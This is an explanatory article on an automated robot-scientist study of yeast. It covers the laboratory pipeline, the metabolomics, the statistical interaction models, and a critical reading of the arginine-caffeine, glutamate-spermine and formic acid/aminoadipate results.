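Another program uses the layout and a list of the available stock solutions to calculate every transfer of liquid. For example, a 200-microlitre well with 5 mM arginine needs 10 microlitres of a 100 mM stock. A Hamilton Microlab Star, a commercial liquid-handling robot, then prepares the plate. The medium also contains ampicillin, an antibiotic that suppresses bacteria but not yeast.

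The plate then goes to Eve. Software writes a script with the growth time and plate reader settings, and a program called Overlord follows this script to coordinate Eve's robots and instruments. Gower points out that robots can log every action, which should make experiments easier to repeat, but that researchers so far make little use of these logs. In his experience, control software is much worse than a human scientist at dealing with the unexpected.

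### Measuring what is inside the cells

To measure the supplement inside the cells, the robots have to stop the cells' chemistry and extract the metabolites. They have to work fast because enzymes stay active after the experiment ends and can quickly change the amounts of small molecules.

After 20 hours, a robot transfers the cultures into an equal volume of methanol at −80°C. In this step, called quenching, the cold almost stops the enzymes. A centrifuge spins the plate for 10 minutes to collect the cells at the bottom of the wells, and the liquid above them is discarded. The Hamilton robot then adds 150 microlitres of hot 80% ethanol to each well and shakes the plate for two minutes, which releases the metabolites. Pressure then forces the liquid through a filter with 0.2-micrometre pores.

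A mass spectrometer measures the filtered extracts. Mass alone cannot identify every metabolite, because some have the same atoms in a different arrangement. The Chalmers instrument therefore also uses ion mobility. It sends the charged molecules through a tube of gas, where an electric field pulls them forward and collisions slow them. Compact molecules generally arrive before bulky ones with the same charge. Software uses the travel time to calculate a collision cross section, roughly the area a molecule presents to the gas.

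The software identifies a metabolite by comparing its mass-to-charge ratio and cross section with a reference library. The group built this library from the metabolites in the Yeast9 model. If nobody had measured the cross section of a common form of an amino acid, the group used a predicted value.

AutonoMS, software that Reder, Bjurström and colleagues developed largely at Chalmers (*AutonoMS*, 2024), controls the instruments. The main obstacle to automation was that the manufacturer had designed its programs for a person at a screen, so AutonoMS operates their windows itself. It loads settings, starts and stops runs, and passes commands between the two computers that control the sampler and the mass spectrometer. A person or another program only has to supply a table describing the experiment. After a run, AutonoMS assigns the raw data to the right wells, calibrates the travel times against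 known substances and measures the size of each metabolite's peak.

The instrument is also fast. In their demonstration, Reder and colleagues ran 368 yeast samples through it in 38 minutes, or about six seconds each. Measurement may have been slower in the 2026 experiments, because the samples first passed through a cartridge that the demonstration had bypassed. Even so, growing the cells probably took far longer than measuring their contents.

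The study involved 976 injections into the mass spectrometer. Of these, 336 were quality controls from reference samples of yeast that people had grown under standard conditions. An instrument's sensitivity can drift during a long run, and repeated measurements of the same reference material reveal the change. If the signal falls by 10%, for example, software can correct the neighbouring samples. The system also injected the samples in random order, so that drift would not affect one condition more than another, and ran blanks of pure solvent to detect material left over from earlier injections.

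The other 640 injections match eight plates, each with eight conditions and ten cultures per condition. Brunnsåker and colleagues count 52 unique conditions rather than 64, presumably because several plates shared conditions such as the plain medium. The conditions include 21 combinations of nutrients and eight treatments (the seven stressors and no stressor).

Before comparing the samples, the software has to correct for the number of cells in each. If a stressed culture contains half as many cells as the reference, most of its metabolite peaks will be about half as large. The software calculates the ratio of each peak to the same peak in the reference, finds the median ratio, here 0.5, and divides all the sample's peaks by it. A metabolite whose peak was equal to the reference now correctly appears twice as high, because half the cells produced the same amount. The method depends on most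 metabolites staying roughly constant per cell, which is less certain under severe stress.

The software uses a Wilcoxon rank-sum test to check whether a supplement raised its own level. This test ranks the measurements from two groups together and checks whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would explain, so a single extreme value has little influence.

This check on the second claim in each hypothesis has three weaknesses. First, the software compares only the cultures without the stressor, but the hypothesis concerns cells exposed to it, and a stressor could change how much of the supplement a cell takes up. Second, the measurement comes at the end of the 20 hours, while AUC sums up growth over the whole period. An amino acid could accumulate early, affect growth and be gone by the time the robot adds the methanol. Third, any medium left on the cells could add to the signal,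 because it contains the supplement.

The group also tested whether the eight conditions on a plate differed in their overall metabolite profiles. They used partial least-squares discriminant analysis, a statistical method that predicts a culture's condition from its metabolites. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the results indicate "high model reliability". For three of the experiments, Brunnsåker's thesis gives cross-validated scores of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing among eight equal groups would score about 0.125. These scores are far better than chance, but the model still often confused one condition with another. Some separation between conditions is also unavoidable, because an amino acid that enters the cells changes its own peak.

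### From growth curves to an interaction effect

The main test of each hypothesis uses the areas under the growth curves. The question is whether the supplement changes the harm that the stressor does, beyond any effect that the supplement has by itself. The group fits this model to the cultures on a plate:

log(AUC) = β₀ + β₁T + β₂S + β₃(T × S) + β₄N + β₅(T × N) + error

T is 1 if the well contains the stressor and 0 otherwise. S is the concentration of the supplement in mM. N is 1 if the well contains the negative control. The logarithm is natural, and β₀ is the expected log AUC of a culture in plain medium.

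The coefficient β₁ describes the effect of the stressor alone, and β₂ the effect of each mM of the supplement alone. The hypothesis depends on β₃, the interaction effect, which applies only when a well contains both. If β₃ is zero, the supplement has the same proportional effect with the stressor as without it. If β₃ is negative, the supplement makes the stressor more harmful, and if it is positive, the supplement protects the cells. The last two terms describe the same effects for the negative control.

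Because the model works with logarithms, adding coefficients amounts to multiplying effects. Suppose that a culture in plain medium has an AUC of 10, that a stressor cuts this to 5, and that 5 mM of a supplement alone cuts it to 9. If the two act independently, the AUC with both should be

10 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 4.5

If the measured AUC is only 2.7, the interaction has multiplied growth by 2.7 / 4.5 = 0.6. Spread over 5 mM, the coefficient is

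β₃ = ln(0.6) / 5 ≈ −0.102

To turn a coefficient into a percentage, one raises e to that power and subtracts 1:

(e^−0.102 − 1) × 100 ≈ −9.7% per mM

Percentage effects per mM multiply rather than add, so five steps of −9.7% reduce growth by 40%, not 48.5%. This matters when comparing the supplement with the negative control, whose effect the group reports for the whole dose. An interaction of −10% per mM comes to −41% over 5 mM, which is a larger effect than a control's −30% at the same dose.

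The calculation assumes that every additional mM has the same proportional effect. The caffeine experiment could hardly test this, because its two arginine doses were 0.1 and 5 mM. The lower dose is so close to zero that the slope practically reflects only the difference between no arginine and 5 mM. An effect that levelled off at 1 mM would give the same result as one that kept growing.

The choice of scale can determine whether two substances seem to reinforce each other. In the example above, the stressor removes 5 units of growth and the supplement removes 1, so subtracting both losses would give an expected combined AUC of 10 − 5 − 1 = 4. A measured value of 4.2 would be better than this, but worse than the 4.5 expected under the group's model. Larger interactions depend less on this choice.

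Percentages also become hard to interpret when the stressor nearly stops growth. If the stressor reduces the AUC from 10 to 0.5 and a supplement raises it to 1.5, growth has increased by 200% but is still only 15% of normal.

The group estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. The software draws wells at random from the data, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has as many as in the original set. Some wells therefore appear several times and others not at all. The software fits the model to this new set, records the coefficients and repeats the procedure 5,000 times. The middle 95% of a coefficient's values form its confidence interval. The same values can be used to calculate a p-value, for example by doubling the share on the less common side of zero. If 10 of the 5,000 interaction effects were positive and the rest negative, p would be 0.004.

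The bootstrap suits these data because it does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or to be equally large in every condition. But it can only capture variation in the data. The number of injections suggests that each hypothesis had a single plate, so the intervals reflect differences between wells, not between plates or days. If a batch of medium was slightly off, for example, all the wells would be affected and the interval could still be narrow.

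### What people did

People prepared the reference samples by hand. They grew yeast overnight, quenched it, poured boiling ethanol over the cells and stored the extract at −80°C. The other manual tasks were preparing stock solutions and moving some plates and files between machines.

Gower gives two reasons why people usually still do such chores in laboratories with robot scientists. A task that is trivial for a person can be expensive to automate, and a machine that refills bottles contributes less to research than one that designs hypotheses. He sees no obstacle in principle to automating these chores and expects it to become worthwhile as laboratories grow. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that custom robotics, or a laboratory layout with fewer handovers, could eliminate the plate transfers. They also suggest adding software to schedule the whole sequence of tasks.

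According to the paper, people provided no intellectual input beyond defining the system's "scope and limitations". That exception is broad, since people chose the databases, the form of the rules, the compounds in stock and the length of the experiments. How autonomous this makes the system is a separate question from how much manual work remains.

The laboratory's regulations required a person to assess the safety of every final plan, even though the second agent had already considered safety when choosing it. The paper does not report how many plans the reviewer rejected. Safety had also affected the group's choice of topic in an earlier yeast experiment, on salt and a nutrient called inositol. The group's software had ranked several other candidates highly, but the group passed over some of them because they involved hazardous substances, such as carcinogens.

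Brunnsåker and colleagues think that additional agents, which are still being developed, could take over the review by searching chemical safety databases and checking plans against the laboratory's own rules. This automated review would be harder to test than the rest of the system, because a bad hypothesis can fail harmlessly on a plate, but a dangerous plan has to be stopped before the robots carry it out.

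## Two predictions that held: arginine with caffeine, glutamate with spermine

In two of the first seven experiments, arginine with caffeine and glutamate with spermine, the supplement changed growth in the predicted direction and had a clearly different effect from the negative control. The caffeine result is stronger because the effect was larger and arginine levels inside the cells rose, as the hypothesis requires. In the spermine experiment, glutamate levels inside the cells did not rise.

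### Arginine and caffeine

The caffeine hypothesis began with this rule, again slightly simplified:

```
covers(A) if
    phenotype(A, increased_resistance, B, C)
    and compound(B, caffeine)
```

The rule's coefficient for arginine was negative, which led to the hypothesis that less arginine makes yeast more resistant to caffeine. The system tested this by adding arginine rather than reducing it.

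The dose of caffeine was 5 mM, or about one gram per litre. Yeast in coffee and cacao fermentations can meet far more, roughly 20 to 80 mM, according to *Experimental evolution of Saccharomyces cerevisiae for caffeine tolerance alters multidrug resistance* (Geck, Moresi and colleagues, 2024). Laboratory strains are much less tolerant, and in the Chalmers experiment 5 mM of caffeine alone reduced AUC by 53.4%.

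Arginine alone reduced AUC by only 2.5% per mM. Its interaction effect with caffeine was much larger, at −19.0% per mM (p < 0.001).

Because these effects multiply, it is easier to see their size by working out the growth at the full dose of 5 mM arginine:

| Culture | Calculation | Growth compared with plain medium |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine only | 0.975⁵ | 88% |
| Caffeine only | 1 − 0.534 | 47% |
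| Both, if their effects were independent | 0.466 × 0.975⁵ | 41% |
| Both, with the interaction | 0.466 × 0.975⁵ × 0.81⁵ | 14% |

The percentages for arginine alone and for the two combinations were calculated from the published coefficients; Brunnsåker and colleagues do not report them. According to the model, a culture with both substances grew about a third as much as it would have if their effects had been independent.

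Alanine, the negative control, also made caffeine more harmful. Its interaction effect at 5 mM was −31.6% (p < 0.01), compared with −65% for arginine at the same concentration. If any added amino acid would do what alanine did, this general effect would lower the expected growth from 41% to 28%. Arginine's own effect would then be to halve growth from 28% to 14%, which is still a large effect. However, the published p-values are for tests of each interaction against zero, not of the difference between the two.

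The comparison also changes when adjusted for nitrogen, since 5 mM of arginine supplies as much nitrogen as 20 mM of alanine. If alanine's effect kept growing at the same rate up to 20 mM, it would reach −78%, a larger effect than arginine's, though it might well level off before then. A control with equal nitrogen would settle the question.

The metabolomics supported the other part of the hypothesis. Cells given the 5 mM dose contained significantly more arginine than cells without the supplement (p < 0.01). Both steps therefore worked as predicted. This is good evidence about a surplus of arginine, but not about a shortage.

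### Does TORC1 explain the caffeine result?

Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that the interaction is "probably mediated by distinct regulation of the TORC1-complex". TORC1 is a group of proteins that adjusts a cell's growth to the available nutrients. *Gtr/Ego-independent TORC1 activation is achieved through a glutamine-sensitive interaction with Pib2* (2018) explains that in yeast it consists of Tor1 or Tor2 and three other proteins. Tor1 and Tor2 are kinases, enzymes that change what other proteins do by attaching phosphate groups to them.

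When amino acids are plentiful, TORC1 promotes protein production and suppresses autophagy, the process by which a cell digests parts of itself. When the cell runs short of amino acids or nitrogen, TORC1 becomes less active and these effects reverse. TOR stands for "target of rapamycin", after a drug that inhibits it. A cell treated with rapamycin behaves in many ways as if it were starving, even in a nutrient-rich medium.

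There is strong evidence that caffeine inhibits TORC1 too. *An mTOR inhibitor discovery system using drug-sensitized yeast* reports that 10 mM caffeine slowed the growth of ordinary yeast and had a greater effect on yeast without the *TOR1* gene. Yeast with I1954V, a mutation that replaces a single isoleucine in the Tor1 protein with valine, resisted the caffeine. Geck and colleagues found a different replacement at the same position in yeast that had evolved in the presence of caffeine. It would be hard to explain why changes at this position protect yeast if Tor1 had nothing to do with caffeine's effects.

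Caffeine probably binds directly to Tor1. *Crosstalk between the mTOR and DNA Damage Response Pathways in Fission Yeast* (2021) reviews studies suggesting that caffeine competes there with ATP, the molecule that supplies kinases such as Tor1 with phosphate groups.

The evidence about arginine is weaker. In mammals, arginine activates TORC1 by at least two routes, one of which uses a sensor protein called CASTOR1. Yeast has no CASTOR proteins, and *The Architecture of the Rag GTPase Signaling Network* (2017) describes how yeast TORC1 responds to arginine as "presently unknown". The review *The Regulatory Role of Key Metabolites in the Control of Cell Signaling* (2020) identifies a different amino acid, glutamine, as the main activator of TORC1 in yeast. The evidence for glutamine is also more direct. *A glutamine sensor that directly activates TORC1* (2021) shows that combining purified TORC1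 with a purified protein called Pib2 outside the cell is enough for glutamine to activate TORC1.

Brunnsåker and colleagues support the link between arginine and TORC1 by citing *Saccharomyces cerevisiae adapted to grow in the presence of low-dose rapamycin* (Dikicioglu, Dereli Eke and colleagues, 2018). In that study, the researchers grew yeast for long periods in 2 nanomolar rapamycin, which inhibits TORC1, with or without control of the oxygen supply and acidity. Under some of these conditions, the cells reduced the activity of genes for making arginine. In cultures with plenty of oxygen and uncontrolled acidity, they also contained more arginine than untreated cells. The experiment shows that inhibiting TORC1 can change a cell's arginine metabolism, but not that extra arginine changes TORC1, because the researchers did not test the effect of adding arginine.

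Even if arginine activates TORC1 in yeast, the Chalmers result is puzzling. Caffeine inhibits TORC1, so an activator should make caffeine less harmful, but arginine made it more harmful. An explanation based on TORC1 would need another step, such as caffeine causing cells to take up much more arginine than usual or to store it differently. The metabolomics cannot rule this out, because the group's check on arginine compared only cultures without caffeine.

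The arginine's location in the cell also matters. Dikicioglu and colleagues note that the vacuole holds more than 90% of a yeast cell's free arginine. The Chalmers robots extracted the contents of whole cells, so most of the extra arginine could have been in the vacuole. TORC1 works at the vacuole's surface, among other places, and a sensor there might respond to arginine on only one side of the membrane.

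Caffeine can harm yeast in other ways too. *Pleiotropic Effects of Caffeine Leading to Chromosome Instability and Cytotoxicity* describes it as relatively non-selective and similar to adenosine, a component of ATP. It inhibits several enzymes and stresses the cell wall, and yeast that lacks parts of the system for maintaining the wall is sensitive to it. Extra arginine could make any of these effects worse, although they are not entirely separate from TORC1, since caffeine activates part of the wall-maintenance system only in cells with a working Tor1 kinase.

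Brunnsåker and colleagues measured growth and metabolites, not the activity of TORC1, so their explanation is a conjecture. One test would be to replace caffeine with rapamycin. If arginine also made rapamycin more harmful, TORC1 would become a much more likely explanation. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with the I1954V strain, at a dose of caffeine high enough to slow its growth. If arginine still made caffeine just as harmful, the interaction would probably depend on something other than caffeine's effect on Tor1. Researchers can also estimate TORC1's activity from the phosphate groups on Sch9, one of the proteins it acts on.

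### Caffeine resistance without arginine

An experiment by Geck and colleagues shows other ways yeast can become resistant to caffeine. High school students and university researchers grew 45 populations of yeast in caffeine for 5 to 10 weeks, usually raising the concentration step by step. The team then sequenced the genomes of 53 clones from these populations. Forty-three of the clones grew significantly faster in caffeine than their ancestors.

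Forty of the 43 had a mutation in *PDR1*, *PDR5* or *SIT4*. Pdr5 pumps drugs, including caffeine, out of the cell, and *PDR1* and *SIT4* influence how many of these pumps the cell makes. Geck and colleagues also found that yeast becomes more tolerant of caffeine when it loses the function of Sit4, Sky1 or Tip41, three proteins that TOR acts through.

This matters for the rule about caffeine-resistant strains because earlier screens had shown that deleting *SKY1* makes yeast more tolerant of caffeine. TOR influences arginine metabolism, so losing a protein that works with TOR could both lower a strain's arginine and, separately, make it resistant to caffeine.

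The supplement experiment is more informative than the pattern that led to it, because it shows that changing the arginine supply changes the effect of caffeine. A shared cause among the mutants could not explain that. But the prediction could have been right by coincidence. The strains might resist caffeine because of their pumps or their TOR signalling, while extra arginine harms caffeine-treated cells for an unrelated reason.

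A more direct test of the original hypothesis would use a strain that cannot make arginine. Researchers could give it different amounts of arginine, from barely enough to plenty, and see whether the cells given the least resist caffeine best. They would have to allow for the slower growth that a severe shortage causes even without caffeine.

### Is the caffeine interaction new?

Brunnsåker and colleagues call the interaction between arginine and caffeine "previously uncharacterized". This may well be true of the pair, but biologists already knew that arginine can change how a yeast responds to a drug.

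*New Mechanisms of Flucytosine Resistance in C. glabrata* (2015) reports a study that used much the same reasoning as the Chalmers system. The researchers screened deletion strains of *S. cerevisiae* and found that five genes involved in arginine metabolism help the yeast tolerate flucytosine (5-flucytosine), an antifungal drug, so they suspected that the amount of arginine might matter. To test this, they added 60 milligrams of arginine per litre to cultures of *Candida glabrata*, a yeast that can infect people. With the drug present, the delay before growth fell from about 12 hours to about 8.

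Arginine also protects fission yeast, a distant relative of brewer's yeast, against antimycin A, which blocks respiration. *Mitochondrial respiration is required to provide amino acids during fermentative proliferation* (2020) describes an experiment that tested 18 amino acids one at a time on fission yeast in a minimal medium with antimycin A. Only arginine restored rapid growth, and it worked almost as well as a mixture of all the amino acids, probably because cells that cannot respire cannot make enough of their own arginine.

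Arginine was protective in both studies but harmful with caffeine in the Chalmers experiment. The Chalmers result is not just another example of a drug that leaves cells short of arginine, because a shortage would have made the supplement helpful.

Earlier caffeine studies may have missed the effect because of the medium they used. Geck and colleagues, for example, ran nearly all their experiments in a rich medium made with yeast extract and peptone, a partly digested protein. Such a medium already contains arginine, whereas in the Chalmers experiment only the supplemented cultures received any.

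### Glutamate and spermine

The spermine hypothesis came from a rule for strains with decreased resistance to spermine. The rule's coefficient for glutamate was positive, so extra glutamate should make spermine more harmful. The system could test this prediction without reversing it.

The cultures contained 1 mM spermine and either 5 or 10 mM glutamate, with 10 mM alanine as the negative control, as Brunnsåker shows in his thesis. Glutamate alone slightly increased growth, but not by a statistically significant amount. In the presence of spermine, it had an interaction effect of −4.6% per mM (p < 0.01). This comes to

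(0.954¹⁰ − 1) × 100 ≈ −38%

at 10 mM, or −21% at 5 mM. Arginine's interaction with caffeine was much stronger, at −65% for 5 mM.

The group has changed its wording for this result. The abstract of *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation* refers to "antagonistic effects between glutamate and spermine". In pharmacology, two substances are antagonistic if one weakens the other's effect, which would mean that glutamate protects the cells. In the retitled preprint, Brunnsåker and colleagues instead describe "synergistic growth inhibition", which fits the negative interaction in the published paper.

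Alanine had the opposite effect to glutamate. At 10 mM, it raised growth in spermine 45.5% above the level predicted from the separate effects of alanine and spermine (p < 0.05). Not every added amino acid would therefore have produced the glutamate result, which Brunnsåker and colleagues count as specific.

Alanine made caffeine more harmful and spermine less harmful, so its effect depends on the stressor. This makes it harder to use alanine as a baseline for what amino acids do in general. The calculation that reduced arginine's share of the caffeine effect to a halving of growth used alanine this way, and another control might have given a larger or smaller share.

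### What spermine does in a yeast cell

Spermine is a polyamine, one of a family of small, flexible molecules with several nitrogen-containing groups. The main polyamines in yeast are putrescine, spermidine and spermine, which have two, three and four of these groups respectively. Inside a cell the groups carry positive charges, so polyamines stick to negatively charged molecules such as DNA and RNA. They help stabilise these molecules and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins.

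Yeast needs spermidine because it uses part of the molecule to complete a protein that keeps ribosomes working properly. Yeast can grow without *SPE4*, the gene for the enzyme that makes spermine, although Brunnsåker and colleagues call spermine essential too.

Large amounts of polyamines are toxic, partly because of their positive charges. Polyamines can displace magnesium, which ribosomes and many enzymes need, and can interfere with membranes. Cells control the amount by adjusting how much they make, take up, export and store in the vacuole. Adding 1 mM spermine to the medium makes cells rely more on these controls, so a deletion strain can be sensitive to spermine if any one of them is faulty.

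Glutamate is a starting material for polyamines. With several steps left out, the pathway is:

glutamate → ornithine → putrescine → spermidine → **spermine**

The last two steps also use material from methionine. Yeast can turn ornithine into arginine or polyamines. The amino acids in the two successful experiments are therefore closely linked in the cell's metabolism, although the stressors have little in common.

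Brunnsåker and colleagues point to another connection, through glutathione metabolism. Cells make glutathione from the amino acids glutamate, cysteine and glycine, and use it to protect themselves against oxidative damage. KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways, links glutamate and spermine through several reactions in this part of metabolism. But a pathway map shows only which molecules a cell can convert into which others, not how much material flows along each route or whether adding one molecule makes another more toxic.

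The direction of the effect is a problem here too if the cells used the extra glutamate to make glutathione. Breaking down spermine produces hydrogen peroxide, which causes oxidative damage, so extra glutathione should have helped the cells cope with spermine better, not worse. The route through ornithine fits the direction, because more glutamate could mean more polyamines in cells that already have too many. However, cells normally make fewer polyamines when they already have plenty, so this route may contribute little.

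### Why glutamate itself may not be the cause

Metabolomics showed no significant rise in glutamate inside the cells, even at the higher dose. Brunnsåker and colleagues therefore call the growth data only "partially consistent" with the hypothesis and suggest that a metabolite the cell makes from glutamate may be responsible.

This is plausible because glutamate is central to a yeast cell's nitrogen metabolism. Cells growing on ammonium use it to make glutamate, then transfer the nitrogen from glutamate to most other amino acids. Suppose a cell normally makes and uses 100 units of glutamate an hour. If it takes up another 30 and uses 130, the amount of glutamate in the cell stays the same, but the cell makes more of some other product, possibly glutamine, proline, ornithine or glutathione.

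The result does not prove that another metabolite is responsible. Brunnsåker and colleagues mark the change in glutamate as inconclusive in their summary table, although they write in the text that it did not increase. With about ten cultures per condition, they could have missed a small rise. They could also have missed one that was temporary or that occurred only in the cultures with spermine.

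Glutamate might act without entering the cells, for example by changing how much spermine the cells take up. Some of yeast's transport proteins carry both amino acids and polyamines, so the two can affect each other's entry. Measuring spermine inside the cells, with and without glutamate, would test this.

Alanine, the negative control, significantly lowered the amount of glutamate inside the cells (p < 0.001) and made them more resistant to spermine. This is what one would expect if glutamate makes spermine more harmful. In this respect, the alanine results fit the original hypothesis better than the results from the glutamate supplement do.

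But alanine may have protected the cells in some other way, such as by competing with spermine for the same transport proteins. It also may not have lowered glutamate in the stressed cells. A better test would change the amount of glutamate inside the cells by several methods and check whether resistance to spermine changes with it each time.

It is harder to judge whether this interaction is new. In the abstract of the 2026 paper, Brunnsåker and colleagues list it among the "novel interactions" that the system identified, but in the discussion they use the weaker phrase "previously underexplored". The only source they cite there for the pair is KEGG, which records reactions, not growth experiments, so an interaction's absence from KEGG is no evidence that it is new. To establish that, researchers would have to compare the result with earlier experiments on polyamine toxicity, including any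 in which the medium happened to contain glutamate.

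## Formic acid: a failed prediction and the aminoadipate follow-up

Three of the nine hypotheses are about formic acid. The system first predicted that glutamate would make the acid more harmful to yeast, but glutamate made it less harmful. The system then used the data from that experiment to identify aminoadipate as a compound that might protect the cells, and a second experiment gave the predicted result. The third hypothesis, about proline, needed no separate experiment because the group's database already had suitable data.

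The aminoadipate finding is the only one the system reached by learning from its own results. It also has the weakest support of the three predictions that held, because aminoadipate is itself toxic and its level inside the cells apparently fell.

### How formic acid harms yeast

Formic acid is the simplest organic acid, with a single carbon atom. In water, some of its molecules give up a proton and become formate. Intact molecules are uncharged and pass easily through the cell membrane, but formate is negatively charged and does not cross easily. The inside of a yeast cell is close to neutral, so almost every molecule that enters gives up its proton there. The protons acidify the cell, and the formate cannot easily leave.

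The cell can pump the protons out again, but this uses energy in the form of ATP. Formate also inhibits cytochrome c oxidase, the last enzyme in the chain that cells use to make ATP by respiration. Yeast can convert some formate into carbon dioxide, but a large dose exceeds this capacity.

The toxicity of a given dose depends heavily on the pH of the medium, because the pH determines how many of the molecules are intact:

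intact share = 1 / (1 + 10^(pH − 3.75))

The undissociated share of formic acid is 85% at pH 3, about 5% at pH 5 and less than 1% at pH 6. A supplement that makes the medium less acidic can therefore protect yeast from formic acid without changing the yeast's metabolism.

Formic acid is a problem for companies that make ethanol and other chemicals from straw, wood and similar plant material. They usually treat the material with heat and acid to release its sugars, and some of the sugars break down into formic acid, which slows the fermentation. Removing the formic acid adds to the cost, so a yeast that tolerates it would be valuable. Some researchers also hope to make formic acid from carbon dioxide and feed it to microbes, which would also need to tolerate it.

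### Glutamate protected the cells

The glutamate hypothesis came from a rule for deletion strains with decreased resistance to formic acid. The rule's coefficient for glutamate was positive, so the system predicted that extra glutamate would make the acid more harmful. A figure in Brunnsåker's thesis gives the doses as 10 mM formic acid with either 1 or 10 mM glutamate.

Instead of a negative interaction effect, Brunnsåker and colleagues found one of +9.5% per mM (p < 0.001). At 10 mM, this comes to

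(1.095¹⁰ − 1) × 100 ≈ +148%

so the cultures grew about two and a half times as much as the separate effects of acid and glutamate would predict. The negative control did far more. At 10 mM, its interaction effect was +486% (p < 0.001), which multiplies growth by almost six. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that it almost cancelled the effect of the acid. If the control made little difference by itself, the acid alone must have cut growth to roughly a sixth of normal.

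The paper's summary table swaps the signs for this hypothesis, listing an increase in resistance as the prediction and a decrease as the result, but the prediction failed either way. The swap is almost certainly a mistake, since the table gives the correct sign for the spermine and proline predictions, which have the same form.

### Was the control alanine or arginine?

A more important inconsistency is that Brunnsåker and colleagues identify the control as alanine in the text of the paper, but Brunnsåker labels it as 10 mM arginine in the thesis. The full names of both control groups in the thesis figure also refer to arginine, although one shorter label reads "L-Ala". Arginine therefore seems more likely. If so, alanine was the control in four of the first seven experiments, not five.

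The choice matters because free arginine is a base that takes up a proton from formic acid, and this experiment would have had equal concentrations of the two. In plain water, 10 mM formic acid has a pH of about 2.9, with 88% of its molecules intact. Adding that much free arginine would raise the pH to around 6 and leave less than 1% intact. The yeast would then grow in a medium with almost no toxic acid, which would explain why the control nearly cancelled the stressor.

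Suppliers also sell arginine as a hydrochloride, which already carries the extra proton and, like alanine, would not neutralise the acid. The main text gives neither the pH of the cultures nor the chemical form of the supplements. There, the group reports only that they dissolved the compounds in sterile water and used a standard minimal medium, which does little to resist changes in pH.

Glutamate could have acted in the same way, though less strongly. Laboratories often use its sodium salt because the free acid dissolves poorly. In water, 10 mM of the salt would raise the pH of 10 mM formic acid from 2.9 to about 4, reducing the share of intact acid from 88% to 36%. Acidity alone could explain the order of the results, with glutamate giving some protection and arginine much more. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment at a fixed pH or by measuring the pH of each mixture.

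### What the failure says about the original link

If the protection does come from the cells' metabolism, the pattern among the deletion strains can be consistent with the result of the experiment. Suppose yeast converts glutamate into a product that helps it withstand formic acid. A mutant that cannot make the conversion would accumulate glutamate and be sensitive to the acid, which is the pattern the regression found. Unmodified cells would convert extra glutamate into more of the protective product.

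Brunnsåker and colleagues also suspect that a product of glutamate was responsible, because glutamate did not clearly increase inside the cells. The prediction about adding glutamate to the medium failed, but the experiment did not fully test the hypothesis, which is about glutamate inside the cells.

The failed prediction is an example of a general problem that *Genesis* (2024), a paper on the group's planned successor to Eve, raises about biological models. The philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can only count against a hypothesis together with the assumptions behind the test. Here those assumptions include that the glutamate accumulates, that normal cells respond as the mutants do, and that the supplement doesn't change the acid itself. A system that learns from failure has to select which of them to reject. The Chalmers software didn't do this and looked for a new compound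 in the data instead.

### How the system arrived at aminoadipate

The refinement starts with the cultures that had received formic acid. If the plate had the usual layout, about ten cultures were grown in each of four conditions: acid alone, acid with 1 mM glutamate, acid with 10 mM glutamate, and acid with the control. For each culture, the system had the area under the growth curve and the sizes of the metabolite peaks after 20 hours.

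The software discards metabolites whose signal is weaker than in blank samples and those missing from more than a third of the samples. It estimates the remaining missing values from the rest of the data. An elastic net then predicts the growth of each culture from its metabolites:

AUC = β₀ + β₁ × metabolite₁ + β₂ × metabolite₂ + …

The software repeats the fit on different subsets of the cultures and ranks the metabolites by the average size of their coefficients. It then picks the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory has in stock, which in this case was aminoadipate. Aminoadipate may not have been the best predictor overall, because the software skips any higher-ranked compound that is not in stock.

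The software then combined aminoadipate with the conditions of the experiment to write a new logic program. The resulting hypothesis was that more aminoadipate makes yeast more resistant to 10 mM formic acid. The same pipeline used for the earlier hypotheses planned and ran the experiment to test this one.

This regression used a few dozen cultures of a single strain to predict growth in formic acid, whereas the one behind the 1,933 hypotheses used thousands of mutants to predict amino acid levels without any stressor. The new regression therefore doesn't require extrapolating from mutants to normal cells or from unstressed to stressed conditions. It could also identify compounds outside the original list of sixteen amino acids, such as aminoadipate.

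But with so few cultures in only four groups, many metabolites can look important. If growth in acid alone is set to 1 and any effects of the supplements by themselves are ignored, the published interactions imply growth of about 1.1, 2.5 and 5.9 in the other three groups. Any metabolite whose level rises across the groups in that order will predict growth well, whatever the reason for the rise. Higher aminoadipate, for example, might be a result of better growth rather than its cause. If the control was arginine and it neutralised the acid, the top of the list could consist largely of substances typical of healthy cells or of cells fed on arginine.

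The choice makes some biological sense. Yeast uses glutamate to make aminoadipate, and King's first robot scientist, Adam, also investigated the enzyme for that step. If glutamate protects cells through one of its products, aminoadipate is a reasonable candidate. But the regression did not use this connection, and glutamate also supplies nitrogen for most of the cell's other amino acids.

In his thesis, Brunnsåker cautions that metabolite levels are volatile and inherently hard to connect to mechanisms, and that mass spectrometry misses a large fraction of a cell's metabolites. If the instrument cannot detect the substance that protects the cells, the regression can at best identify something that varies with that substance.

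Brunnsåker and colleagues are also inconsistent about which experiment supplied the data. They name hypothesis 3, about glutamate and formic acid, in the text, but hypothesis 4, about glutamine and acetic acid, in a note to the summary table and a figure caption. The data must have come from the experiment on hypothesis 3, because the regression predicts growth in formic acid and no other first-round experiment used it. The text and the caption also refer readers to the spermine results instead of the formic acid results, perhaps because the group reordered its experiments while revising the paper.

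### The aminoadipate experiment

Aminoadipate had an interaction effect with formic acid of +7% per mM (p < 0.05). The control, proline, did not have the same effect, so Brunnsåker and colleagues consider the result specific to aminoadipate. They call it a "partial rescue" and write that it confirms the hypothesis.

They caution that the result may reflect saturation, because aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic alone. In saturation, one substance has already done most of the damage, leaving little for the second to do. The two together are then less harmful than their separate effects would suggest, even if neither protects against the other.

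An invented example shows how this can look like a rescue. Suppose that a culture in plain medium has an AUC of 10, that formic acid cuts this to 2, and that 10 mM aminoadipate alone cuts it to 4. The model expects a culture with both to have an AUC of

10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8

An interaction of +7% per mM would raise this to

0.8 × 1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.6

This is twice the expected value, but less than the 2 that the culture would have reached in formic acid alone. The interaction would be positive even though aminoadipate would have made a culture in the acid grow worse.

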